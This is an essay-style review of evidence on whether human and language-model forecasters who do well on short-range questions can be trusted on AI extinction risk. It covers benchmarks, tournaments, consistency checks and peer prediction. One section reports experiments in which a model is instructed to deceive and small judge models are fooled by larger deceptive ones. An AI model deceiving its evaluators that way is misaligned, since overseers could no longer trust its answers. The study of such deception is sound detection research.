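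Language models can misjudge an expected value by leaving out unlikely extremes. In two of Murray and colleagues' nine cyber scenarios, the model's estimates implied that the AI of the time reduced the expected damage. The model's explanations partly account for this, since one reason it gave was that AI tools can mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. But the model also tended to replace a wide, lopsided range of outcomes with a narrow, symmetrical one. Suppose an attack usually costs $1 million but has a 5% chance of costing $100 million. The expected cost is about $6 million, but leaving out the $100 million case lowers the estimate to $1 million.

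## Does accuracy on questions that resolve carry over to those that do not?

No method for estimating a probability without a good reference class has a track record on events like human extinction, so people tend to judge the forecaster instead. If someone has forecast elections, wars and inflation accurately, their estimate of 1% or 10% for extinction seems to deserve more weight than a stranger's. The same reasoning now favours the language models that forecast ordinary events about as well as the best humans.

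Judging forecasters' long-range probabilities by their short-range record assumes that skill at questions that resolve soon goes with skill at questions that resolve late or never. Suppose the correlation between the two across forecasters is r. Someone two standard deviations above average on short-range questions should then be about 2r standard deviations above average on the others. They would still be exceptional if r were 0.8, but barely distinguishable from average if r were 0.1. Even if the correlation were perfect, we would learn only how the forecasters rank, and the best of them could still be badly wrong about extinction.

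### ForecastBench

Many tests of forecasting by language models use questions whose answers are already known, so the model may have read the answer in training. Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *ForecastBench* by asking only about future events. They release a new set of questions every two weeks, and software scores the forecasts as the outcomes become known.

Half the questions are *market questions*, which come from prediction markets and forecasting sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus. The other half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from statistical series. One example is whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%. Forecasters give up to eight probabilities for each dataset question, for dates between 7 days and 10 years ahead.

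Forecasts for those longer dates could eventually test directly whether skill carries over, at least for ordinary statistics. But from the first round, in July 2024, only the forecasts up to one year ahead have come due. The three-year forecasts come due in July 2027 and the ten-year ones in July 2034.

Superforecasters answered 200 questions in that first round, and their median forecast clearly beat the best of the 17 models that Karger and colleagues tested. Leading models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did about as well as the median forecast from a survey of people with little or no forecasting experience.

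Two years later the gap had nearly closed. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, has several models make forecasts, and uses another model to combine them. If Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap like the one observed 41% of the time. For the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind, the figure was about 15%.

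A test can miss a real difference, and the institute said only that parity was likely. On market questions alone, Cassi's system was the first named AI system to rank above the superforecasters. The institute considers these questions the better test of judgement because they often concern novel, one-off events.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, recomputed the market scores from the public data as of 11 August. The Brier Index in the table is 100 × (1 − √B), where B is a Brier score adjusted for question difficulty. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always answers 50% gets 50. The third column gives the forecaster's Brier score minus the market's score on the same questions, so a negative number means the forecaster beat the market.

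| Forecaster, market questions only | Brier Index | Difference from the market (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi's system | 76.6 | −0.022 (−0.040 to −0.006) |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 | −0.017 (−0.035 to −0.002) |
| Anyone who copied the price in the prompt | 70.9 | +0.008 |
| ForecastBench's own test models, with the price | 68.1 | |
| The same models, without the price | 51.5 | |

Cassi's one-point lead over the superforecasters is small relative to the uncertainty. The lead is 0.005 in Brier score, and each interval extends about 0.017 on either side of its estimate.

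### Is the comparison fair?

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, published a reply, *Not So Fast*, eight days after the institute's announcement. Its first objection is that the human scores date from a single exercise in July 2024. The superforecasters hardly updated their forecasts and worked largely alone, although experiments have found that teams do better than individuals. AI developers have kept improving their systems since then.

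The humans and the newer systems also answered different questions, so the institute compares them indirectly, using difficulty adjustments, a method it acknowledges becomes less reliable over time. On market questions, it compares both with the market price, which assumes that beating the market by a given amount was as hard in 2024 as in 2026. If markets have become more accurate since 2024, perhaps because traders now use AI, the same lead would take more skill today, and the comparison would overrate the humans relative to the newer systems. Dominus checked whether an unusual mix of easy and hard questions had distorted the humans' score, and found that correcting for it moved the score by only 0.0006.

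One objection to the human baseline is that it is old, but another favours the models. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the benchmark compares single models with the median of a crowd, which is usually more accurate than its members. That complaint seems fair for a single chatbot, but less so for Cassi's system, which is itself a small crowd.

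Good Judgment's other main objection is that forecasters can copy market prices. ForecastBench shows them the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, and GPT-4.5's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. A forecaster who repeats the market price may know nothing about the event.

Copying market prices can't alone explain the top scores, since a forecaster who submitted every price unchanged would get 70.9 and Cassi's system got 76.6. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some referred to them in their written reasons. But most AI systems do worse than the market. Of 527 forecasters that Dominus tested, 442 were significantly less accurate than the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days more recent than the price they saw. After correcting for the number of tests, Dominus found none that demonstrably beat the due-date price. Cassi's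 system and the superforecasters came closest, and they pass a separate test, which is defensible because others had singled them out before the analysis.

Some of these objections don't apply to later contests. Metaculus runs tournaments in which ten professional forecasters with strong records answer the same new questions as AI systems. The professionals can talk to each other, and the AI systems can't see their forecasts. Metaculus scores the AI team by 100 × ln(a/b), where a and b are the probabilities that the AI team and the human team gave to the actual outcome. The AI team's average was −20 in the second quarter of 2025, which means it typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the humans did. In spring 2026, its average over 99 questions was −1.25, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37.

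*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports that the difference narrowed further to −0.26, which is far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual humans still took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten in spring.

The best AI systems are now roughly level with top human forecasters on short-range questions, even against live opponents. Most of these systems are purpose-built to search the web and combine several models. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind. Someone who asks an ordinary chatbot about extinction may therefore not be getting a forecast from a system that has matched top humans.

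### What the record depends on

A language model's good forecasting record can depend heavily on seeing market prices. Without the market price, ForecastBench's own test models, which lack the tools that the competing systems use, scored only slightly better than always answering 50%. Showing them the price raised their score by about 16 points. No comparable price exists for human extinction, because bets on it would reveal almost nothing about what traders believe.

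Language models also have an advantage in finding and processing data. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with an AI forecasting company, writes that he once doubted language models could compete with skilled forecasters but now thinks they are close. He attributes much of their success to speed. A model can do a week's research in half an hour and base almost every part of a forecast on past frequencies. To answer a single question, one system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government documents. Faster research helps with questions about elections, but it can't supply a base rate for an event that has no precedent.

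Expecting little to change also helps a forecaster build a good record. Two-thirds of the yes-or-no questions in Metaculus's spring tournament resolved as "no", and Metaculus prompts its own AI forecasters to put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. This is sensible advice for forecasting next month's news, but for extinction it has the same flaw as extrapolating from humanity's record of survival.

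The questions also have to include conditional ones, because forecasting a catastrophe that takes several steps requires conditional probabilities, such as the chance that people lose control of AI systems if those systems start seeking power. Alexander reports that about a year ago the Forecasting Research Institute found models significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. A new test is under way. The experts Alexander spoke to expect gradual improvement but still rate the models below top superforecasters on such questions.

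The institute is also using the computer strategy game *Freeciv* to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and play on from there many times, which gives them the true distribution of outcomes. This could give a forecaster a measurable record on questions like "What would this policy change?", though only in a world far simpler than ours.

AI progress is the subject closest to the extinction question, and forecasters have a poor record on it. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics, by the end of the year. An AI system solved one in September. Repeated misses in the same direction are hard to explain as bad luck, although a single miss proves little, since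 events given a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Some experts also doubt that AI is a special case.

A good overall record can hide such a weakness. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of 1,000 events, 100 of which happen, is perfectly calibrated overall. But 90 of those 100 could come from 980 ordinary questions and the other 10 from just 20 questions about AI. Half of the AI events would then have happened, although the forecaster gave each a 10% chance. Human crowds may have a similar problem. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* describes an analysis of about a million questions on four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some of the most consequential areas.

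### Forecasts that waited 25 years

Direct evidence on long-range forecasting is scarce because someone has to collect forecasts and then wait years for the outcomes. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, uses forecasts that Tetlock collected in 1988 and 1997. He asked small groups of specialists and well-informed generalists for the probability of various events within 5, 10 and 25 years. All of these periods had ended by 2022.

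The questions were about which countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. Tetlock and colleagues call these "slow-motion variables" because change is uncommon but not extremely rare. Over 25 years, 12% of the nuclear questions and 23% of the border questions resolved "yes".

On nuclear weapons, specialists were more accurate than generalists, with an average Brier score of 0.034 against 0.057. They beat a rule that always predicted no change over 10 and 25 years, and a rule that used the actual frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance. On borders, specialists had no advantage, scoring 0.097 against the generalists' 0.092. Errors on the border questions also grew with time about two and a half times as fast as errors on the nuclear questions.

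This is good evidence that some people can forecast some things 25 years ahead, which sceptics had called impossible. But the advantage depended on the subject, even though nuclear weapons and borders are both part of international politics and the forecasters had similar training. It would be hard to know in advance whether forecasting AI is more like forecasting nuclear weapons or borders.

The study also has serious limits, which the researchers acknowledge. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent roughly a minute on each country. They had to answer in multiples of 10%, so anyone who thought the chance was 3% had to round it to zero. Almost two-thirds of all answers were zero. Such a scale can't show whether anyone judged small risks well, and much of the argument about extinction is over small risks.

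In the study's most relevant question, forecasters in 1997 gave the probability that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within 10, 25, 50 and 100 years. Such an event had no close precedent, because nobody had done so since 1945, when only one country had nuclear weapons. The table gives the average answers.

| Period from 1997 | Specialists in nuclear proliferation | Others |
|---|---|---|
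| 10 years | 5% | 13% |
| 25 years | 11% | 18% |
| 50 years | 29% | 30% |
| 100 years | 40% | 42% |

The specialists have the better record so far, both on the spread of nuclear weapons and on nuclear war. But their record doesn't help us estimate the risk over 100 years, because both groups gave almost the same answer. That agreement is odd given their 25-year estimates, which were 11% for the specialists and 18% for the others. At a constant yearly risk, those would imply 37% and 55% over a century. The specialists' 100-year estimate was slightly above the implied figure, and the others' was well below theirs.

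The specialists' better score on nuclear war also depends on a single outcome. Tetlock and colleagues calculated that if a nuclear war had broken out by 2007, the specialists' average Brier score would have been 0.85, worse than the others' 0.73. A forecaster who dismisses a catastrophe will have the better record until it happens. Tetlock and colleagues suggest using the harsher logarithmic score for such questions, though it can't help with extinction because nobody would be left to score the forecasts.

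### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. Participants made forecasts on short-range and long-range questions, exchanged arguments and tried, mostly without success, to change each other's minds. The final median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters.

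The superforecasters had the stronger records on short-range questions, so anyone who trusts records would lean towards their 0.38%. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* found that superforecasters and experts answering questions in their own fields were almost equally accurate on these. Both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public, but the typical individual in either group did not beat a simple rule that predicted no change.

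That removes one reason to prefer the superforecasters' lower estimate of extinction risk, but it gives no reason to prefer the experts' higher estimate or to assume the truth is in the middle. If two doctors with equally good records disagree about a patient, we can't tell from their records who is right.

The institute also compared individuals' short-range accuracy with their long-range risk estimates. If the more accurate forecasters had given consistently lower risks, whichever group they belonged to, that would have been some evidence for a lower risk, but all the correlations were close to zero. A weak relationship is still possible. With at most 169 people, a correlation has to be about 0.15 to be distinguishable from chance, and luck on the 38 questions would make any real correlation look weaker.

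A more basic reason these questions provide little evidence about extinction is that an outcome can help decide between two views only if the views gave it different probabilities. Several of the 38 questions were about things like the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, which was $7.50 per kilogram in 2024. Experts had expected $3.50 and superforecasters $4.50. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 3% has no reason to expect a different hydrogen price from someone who puts it at 0.38%, so even thousands of such questions would not help settle their disagreement.

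The questions about AI are more promising, and the two groups did differ on them. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual outcomes on three language-model tests and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
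| Score on MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal standard at the Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

The superforecasters and the experts both underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. The four outcomes aren't independent, because faster progress would raise all four results together. Treated as one surprise, they favour the experts by perhaps 3 to 1, compared with about 65 to 1 if they were independent and the ratios could be multiplied.

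The benchmark results are evidence about the speed of AI progress, which is only part of the disagreement. The superforecasters who assessed Carlsmith's argument were more confident than Carlsmith that the relevant AI systems would be possible. They gave a lower overall probability because they doubted the later steps, in which such systems take power. Faster progress might make those steps more likely by leaving less time for safety work, but the benchmark results don't test this.

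More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%. A "yes" would favour the experts by 9 to 1, while a "no" would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.1 to 1. The institute also hopes to learn whether people who are accurate over five to eight years have distinctive views on extinction. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI* (2023) lists an imperfect fit with long-term questions as one problem with relying on excellent forecasters, and the tournament has so far produced no evidence against this.

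### Models that know nothing after 1930

Waiting is the main obstacle in all of these studies. The AI researcher Owain Evans has proposed avoiding it by training a *vintage language model*, a model trained only on text written before a chosen past date. Researchers could ask it about events after that date and score its answers immediately. They could also choose events that were unprecedented at the time, such as the development of nuclear weapons or the Moon landing for a model with a cutoff of 1930.

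Two such models are talkie, with a cutoff of 1930, and TypewriterLM, with a cutoff of 1913, before the First World War. Talkie's developers measured the model's surprise at descriptions of later events. Surprise is the model's logarithmic score on a text, which rises as the text becomes less probable. If a model has no information from after 1930, descriptions of later events should on average have higher surprise than descriptions of earlier ones.

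However, the surprise a model assigns to a sentence differs from a forecast. A sentence about a satellite launch may be improbable because the model gives the launch a low probability, or because the vocabulary was missing from its training data. Comparing two similar sentences, one true and one false, reduces this problem. But as with the biased coin, the probabilities a model gives to words reflect what people tend to write, which may differ from what they expect to happen. A test of calibration requires the model to state probabilities for clear questions, about events that didn't happen as well as events that did.

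Leakage of later text could ruin such a test. A library may give the wrong date for a book, or a reprint from 1960 may add a new introduction to a text from 1910. A few leaked facts can make a model look much better at forecasting than it is. If 20 of 100 events happened and a model with no skill gives each a probability of 20%, its Brier score is 0.160. If it has read about five of those that happened and gives them 99%, its score improves to 0.128. Researchers can look for leaks by asking about details that nobody could have guessed, such as the names of later heads of government, but a model may have picked up the general course of events without the names.

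Vintage models are also small compared with the leading models, partly because far less text survives from before 1930 than exists today. Their size makes their failures hard to interpret. If talkie gave nuclear weapons a very low probability, it might be because nobody could have foreseen them in 1930, or because the model was too small to combine the available clues. Success would be more informative, if leakage could be ruled out.

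Hindsight in the choice of questions may be the hardest problem to fix. A researcher writing questions for a 1930 model will think of a second world war, nuclear weapons and computers much more easily than of the disasters that people in 1930 feared but that never happened. A set made up mostly of famous events would have a high share of "yes" answers, so it would favor models that expect dramatic events over cautious forecasters. It would be better to draw the questions from the period itself, for example by scoring every prediction in a fixed selection of 1930 newspapers.

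Even then, there would be few independent cases. The Second World War would determine the answers to many questions about borders, governments and weapons, so a hundred questions about the 1940s might provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones. Models with different cutoffs would help by adding other periods. But every catastrophe in the set would be one that people survived and wrote about, so the test could never include a question about human extinction whose answer was "yes".

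Vintage models could still test whether accuracy on ordinary questions carries over to unprecedented events, which neither ForecastBench nor the tournament can yet do. Researchers could train many versions of a 1930 model, score each on ordinary questions about the next year or two, and then score the same versions on developments that had no precedent in 1930. If the versions that did best on the first task also did best on the second, that would be the first direct evidence that accuracy carries over.

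## How can a forecast be tested without an outcome?

Vintage models might one day show whether skill on ordinary questions carries over to unprecedented ones, but they can't be used to score an answer about human extinction. Some tests need no outcome because they compare a forecaster's answers with each other, with the same forecaster's later answers, or with other forecasters' answers.

### Answers that contradict each other

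A *consistency check* asks a forecaster logically related questions and tests whether the answers obey the laws of probability. Suppose a model gives a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction this century and, in a separate conversation, an 80% chance that it doesn't. If those answers were prices for bets that pay $1, a trader could buy both bets for 90 cents, collect $1 whatever happened, and keep 10 cents. Nobody could collect on extinction, so the profit only measures how inconsistent the answers are.

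Another check is to compare forecasts for different deadlines. Extinction by 2035 can't be more likely than extinction by 2100. If a model assigns 4% to 2035 and 3% to 2100, a trader can sell the model the 2035 bet for 4 cents and buy the 2100 bet from it for 3 cents. Whenever the trader has to pay out on the 2035 bet, the 2100 bet pays the trader the same amount, so the trader always keeps at least a cent.

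The probabilities a model gives for the steps of a scenario must also be consistent, because P(A and B) equals P(A) times P(B given A). Let A be people losing control of AI this century, and B be AI causing human extinction this century. A model might say 20% for A, 40% for B given A, and 3% for both, although its first two answers imply 8% for both. To profit from this inconsistency, the trader now needs three bets, one of which is refunded if A doesn't happen. The table shows the trader's profit in cents.

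| Trade | No A | A without B | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a $1 bet on "A and B" for 3 cents | −3 | −3 | +97 |
| Sell a $1 bet on B, void without A, for 40 cents | 0 | +40 | −60 |
| Sell a 40-cent bet on A for 8 cents | +8 | −32 | −32 |
| Total | +5 | +5 | +5 |

The sure profit of 5 cents is the gap between 8% and 3%.

### Ten checks and a common measure

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a general test in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. They took 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 that a model had written from news articles. They then generated logically related questions and put each question to the forecaster separately. Because the original questions had all resolved, they could also check whether more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

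To compare different kinds of contradiction, they needed a common unit. The trader's profit in cents won't do, because it treats 1% and 89% for opposite outcomes as no worse than 50% and 60%. Their *arbitrage measure* is instead the largest improvement in the logarithmic score that someone could guarantee by correcting the answers. For an event given p and its opposite given q, it works out as

−2 ln(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

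If a model gives extinction a 10% probability and survival 80%, the best correction is 14.3% and 85.7%. This improves the combined score of the two answers by 0.020 whether or not extinction happens, so we can tell that the corrected answers are better without knowing the outcome. The guaranteed gain is small. If extinction happened, the correction would reduce the combined loss from 3.91 to 3.89.

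Paleka and colleagues count a consistency check as failed when their measure of inconsistency reaches 0.01. That is roughly its value when a model gives an event a 50% chance of happening and a 60% chance of not happening. If the model gives 1% and 89% instead, the total is still 10 points away from 100%, but the measure rises to 0.057. It is therefore stricter with the small probabilities that matter in forecasts of extinction.

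The table lists the ten checks and how often OpenAI's o1-mini, a strong reasoning model at the time, failed each one on the questions from forecasting sites. The last two columns give the correlation across forecasters between inconsistency and Brier score. A positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters were more accurate.

| Check | Rule | o1-mini failures | Correlation, site questions | Correlation, news questions |
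|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | Two wordings of A get the same answer | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
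| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most their sum | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| Double conditional | The same rule with three events | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) is the average of P(A given B) and P(A given not B), weighted by the chances of B and not B | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
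| All ten together | | | 0.62 | 0.49 |

The two conditional checks predicted accuracy well on both sets of questions. Better results on negation, the most obvious check, went with higher accuracy on one set but lower accuracy on the other.

Better models tend to be both more consistent and more accurate, which could produce these correlations even if consistency had no special connection with forecasting. Paleka and colleagues report that error rates on MMLU, a general-knowledge exam, had correlations of 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier scores on the two sets. Consistency over all ten checks correlated only slightly more strongly with the Brier scores than this exam, which does not test forecasting, although the conditional checks correlated much more strongly. The sample of forecasters was also small, and all of the models date from 2024.

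The same team has published 3,000 checks built from 900 questions that resolve by the end of 2028. Developers can run them now. Once the questions resolve, researchers can see whether consistency predicted accuracy several years ahead, which is still much less than a century.

### How incoherent are current models?

Ten kinds of check can miss contradictions that involve many answers at once. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, searched for every contradiction within a set of answers. They showed 15 models the last 60 daily returns of a stock and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in one of four ranges, or in some combination of them. They asked each of the 14 resulting questions in a separate session, then used a standard optimisation method to find the largest profit a trader could guarantee per dollar staked.

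This profit is also the smallest margin within which every answer could be adjusted to make the whole set coherent. The answers of 10% and 80% would score 0.05, because moving each by 5 points is enough to make them coherent.

The most coherent model, GPT-OSS-120B, averaged 0.002 over 100 combinations of stock and date, so corrections of about 0.2 percentage points were typically enough to make its probabilities coherent. Mistral Small 3.2 averaged 0.199, or about 20 points. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but more coherent models were usually more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

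Andrews and Sarkar then varied the prompts for GPT-OSS-120B. Adding remarks that shouldn't matter, such as that the user had coffee that morning, often made the answers less coherent. Incoherence rose most, about tenfold, with remarks like a user's uninformed hunch that the probability was around 70%. Adding a real news headline also increased it. Averaging repeated answers barely helped, because 95% of the answers were identical in all five runs. Linking questions across two stocks or two days increased incoherence even when the number of questions stayed the same. This is worrying for forecasts of extinction, since any extinction scenario links many events.

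One variant asked about single trading days two, five and ten years ahead. The test works just as well for these dates, even though no outcome exists yet. Incoherence was between 0.7 and 0.8 points at all three horizons, roughly four times the figure for the next day. These questions were about stock returns and the prompt included 60 data points, so the errors may differ in size on a question with no data.

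Forecasting systems that search the web can be much less coherent. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026), in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, gave a GPT-5.1 system questions from ForecastBench together with their opposites. Each pair of probabilities should have added up to 100%, but the sum was typically off by about 22 percentage points (an average squared error of 0.047). For longer lists of outcomes where exactly one had to happen, the sum was typically off by about 47 points. The system searched separately for each question, so some of the contradictions may come from finding different articles.

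### Coherent and wrong

Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality* that, by the Dutch book theorems, if a model passes the full test, some consistent probability distribution fits all its answers. No further test of the same answers can then show that they are irrational, although the distribution could still be terrible.

It is also easy to be coherent without forecasting well. A forecaster who answers 50% to every question passes the negation, paraphrase and expected-evidence checks, and one who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150% tomorrow passes them all.

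Experiments show that removing contradictions does little by itself to improve accuracy. Paleka and colleagues built a forecaster that asks GPT-4o mini related questions and adjusts its answers to make them more consistent. The forecaster did better on the consistency checks used for the adjustment, but not reliably on others, and its forecasts didn't reliably become more accurate. Yuan, Alur and colleagues moved GPT-5.1's answers to the nearest consistent set, which removed every contradiction but lowered the Brier score by only 2.8%. When a language model without special training reconciled the answers, it also removed every contradiction, but the Brier score rose by 4%. A model trained for the task did better on accuracy, but training for consistency risks teaching a model the rules of probability and nothing more about the world.

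Even an ordinary chatbot can look coherent when related questions are asked together. When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 questions in one prompt, GPT-OSS-120B's incoherence almost vanished. A model that has just written 10% for extinction only has to subtract to get 90% for survival. Asking the questions in separate conversations is a better and much harder test.

### Scoring a report by other reports

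A model might also give a coherent set of answers that its own information suggests are false. Researchers can discourage this without knowing the truth by comparing the model's answers with those of other participants.

One of the earliest methods is the *Bayesian truth serum*, which Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each respondent answers a question and predicts how everyone else will answer. An answer's score is the logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share, so answers that are more common than predicted score above zero. Suppose a panel predicts that 25% of its members will say the risk of extinction from AI exceeds 1%, and 40% say so. Those members score ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and those who denied it score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. Respondents also get points for accurate predictions.

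Answering honestly raises a respondent's expected score because people who hold a view tend to expect it to be more common than people who don't hold it do. They should therefore expect their own view, rather than any other, to be surprisingly common. The proof assumes that respondents start with the same beliefs and differ only in the evidence they have seen.

*Peer prediction* is the general name for scoring a report by how much it helps to predict other participants' reports. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models:

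1. A model called the *source* answers a question.
2. Another model, the *target*, answers it separately.
3. A third model, the *expert*, gives the probability of the target's answer without seeing the source's.
4. The expert reads the source's answer and gives the probability again.
5. The source earns the logarithm of the new probability divided by the old one.

If the source's answer raises the expert's probability from 2% to 5%, the source earns ln 2.5, or 0.92. The participants then swap roles. The expert can earn a logarithmic score of its own, which gives it a reason to report its probabilities honestly.

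An informative answer should do well because someone who solves a tricky problem can often guess where others will go wrong, while someone who gets it wrong can't help the expert predict the right solution.

Qiu and colleagues tested peer prediction on about 37,000 questions with known answers, which they hid from the method. In one test, they told one copy of a model to be honest and another to deceive. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest copy scored higher on 80% of questions when the copies had 3 billion parameters, and on 72% when they were copies of Mistral 7B. When a small model was asked to judge the answers directly, it did worse than chance against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction tended to work better as the gap in size grew, probably because a weak expert can't solve the problem itself and has to rely on the source.

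These results are encouraging, but none of the questions was a forecast, and the method's performance depended heavily on the subject. Scores correlated strongly with accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and biology (0.82), but the correlation was only 0.02 in the humanities and was negative in general knowledge (−0.56). Estimating extinction risk takes broad judgement about technology and institutions, so the results in the humanities may be a better guide to how the method would perform on it than those in mathematics. The method can also fail when too few participants are honest. In one experiment with four participants, deceptive answers scored better than honest ones once at least half the participants were deceptive, though the problem was less severe with a smaller expert.

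In theory, peer prediction gives participants an incentive to report their beliefs honestly, but it doesn't ensure that those beliefs are accurate. A participant who holds a false belief should report it, and can earn the maximum score for doing so.

### Do the models have separate information?

Peer prediction can't distinguish people who measured the same thing from people who copied the same source. If two people measure a table, each person's figure helps to predict the other's, but it would help just as much if both had copied the length from the same catalogue, even if the catalogue was wrong.

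Language models may all be repeating published estimates of the probability of extinction. Suppose that several models answer 10% because they have read the same surveys. An expert who has also read them will expect 10% from the start, so the models will all score low. If the expert hasn't read them, the models will all score high, because one model's 10% will predict another's surprisingly well. Neither result is evidence about whether 10% is right. A model that answered 1% based on its own evidence would probably score worse than the others, unless its answer also helped the expert predict theirs.

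Comparing many answers can expose a model's random errors. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that the random variation between runs of one model was almost independent, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.03. But the comparison will usually miss errors that the model shares with other models, and researchers have measured such correlated errors on forecasts and estimates.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got an exam question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, even though at least one model was right on 98.4% of them. The best single model scored 90.5%.

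Shared training text is only one possible cause of shared mistakes. A plausible wrong answer could mislead models trained on different text, and it would mislead people too. Peer prediction would reward the shared mistake whatever its cause. The problem may grow as models improve, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

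Models trained on deliberately different texts would come closer to meeting the assumption, as would a panel that includes people. But Spiro found a hint that people share the models' biases. Across five subject areas, the models' average errors had a correlation of 0.87 with those that human forecasters made before ChatGPT existed. Five data points are too few to establish much, but the result is consistent with models having learned their biases from human writing.

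### Predictable changes of mind

Someone who expects to raise a forecast next month should raise it now. More exactly, today's probability should equal the expected value of tomorrow's.

The forecaster who split her belief between an alarming and a reassuring view of AI follows this rule. She put the risk of extinction at 5.1% and the chance of a serious loss-of-control incident by 2030 at 26%. The incident would raise her extinction estimate to about 15.45%, and its absence would lower it to about 1.45%. The average weighted by probability, 0.26 × 15.45% + 0.74 × 1.45%, is 5.1%, the same as her current estimate. She expects her estimate to change, but the possible increase and decrease cancel out when weighted by their probabilities.

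Mathematicians call a quantity with this property a *martingale*. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, used it to test how models reason. A separate model read each step of the reasoning and rated how strongly the text favoured an answer. He and colleagues then fitted a line,

change in belief = slope × earlier belief + constant,

and called the slope the Martingale Score. It should be zero. A positive slope means that beliefs which start high tend to rise relative to those that start low, which He and colleagues call entrenchment.

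They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, on forecasting, contested questions of value, and decisions about academic papers. When the models reasoned step by step, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, task and prompt. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, so two beliefs that started 50 points apart would drift almost 2 points further apart with each step. It averaged 0.103 on questions of value, which no outcome can settle. On forecasting, set-ups with slopes further from zero had worse Brier scores. Two copies of a model debating a forecasting question showed no clear entrenchment.

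Some of this has a less troubling explanation. Writers often begin cautiously and end firmly without having changed their minds, and a model that has learned to write like them would get a positive slope. But random measurement error probably makes the slope look too low, because if a rating of the earlier belief is too high by chance, the next change will tend to look like a fall. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the same test to AI agents that run experiments, warns about this kind of bias and treats a negative slope as a sign of overreaction.

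The slope also misses two errors that matter for forecasts of extinction. The first is a steady drift. If every forecast rises by 3 points, the slope is zero and the drift shows up only in the constant. Top forecasters' repeated underestimates of AI progress could be an error of this kind, if they keep revising in the same direction. The second is ignoring all evidence, since a model that always repeats 10% also gets a slope of zero, which is a perfect score.

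*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale rule to a model that answers the same question repeatedly and can see its earlier answers. Those answers add no information about the world, so the model's belief shouldn't shift systematically. A user can try a rough version of this test by asking a chatbot the same question about extinction several times in one conversation.

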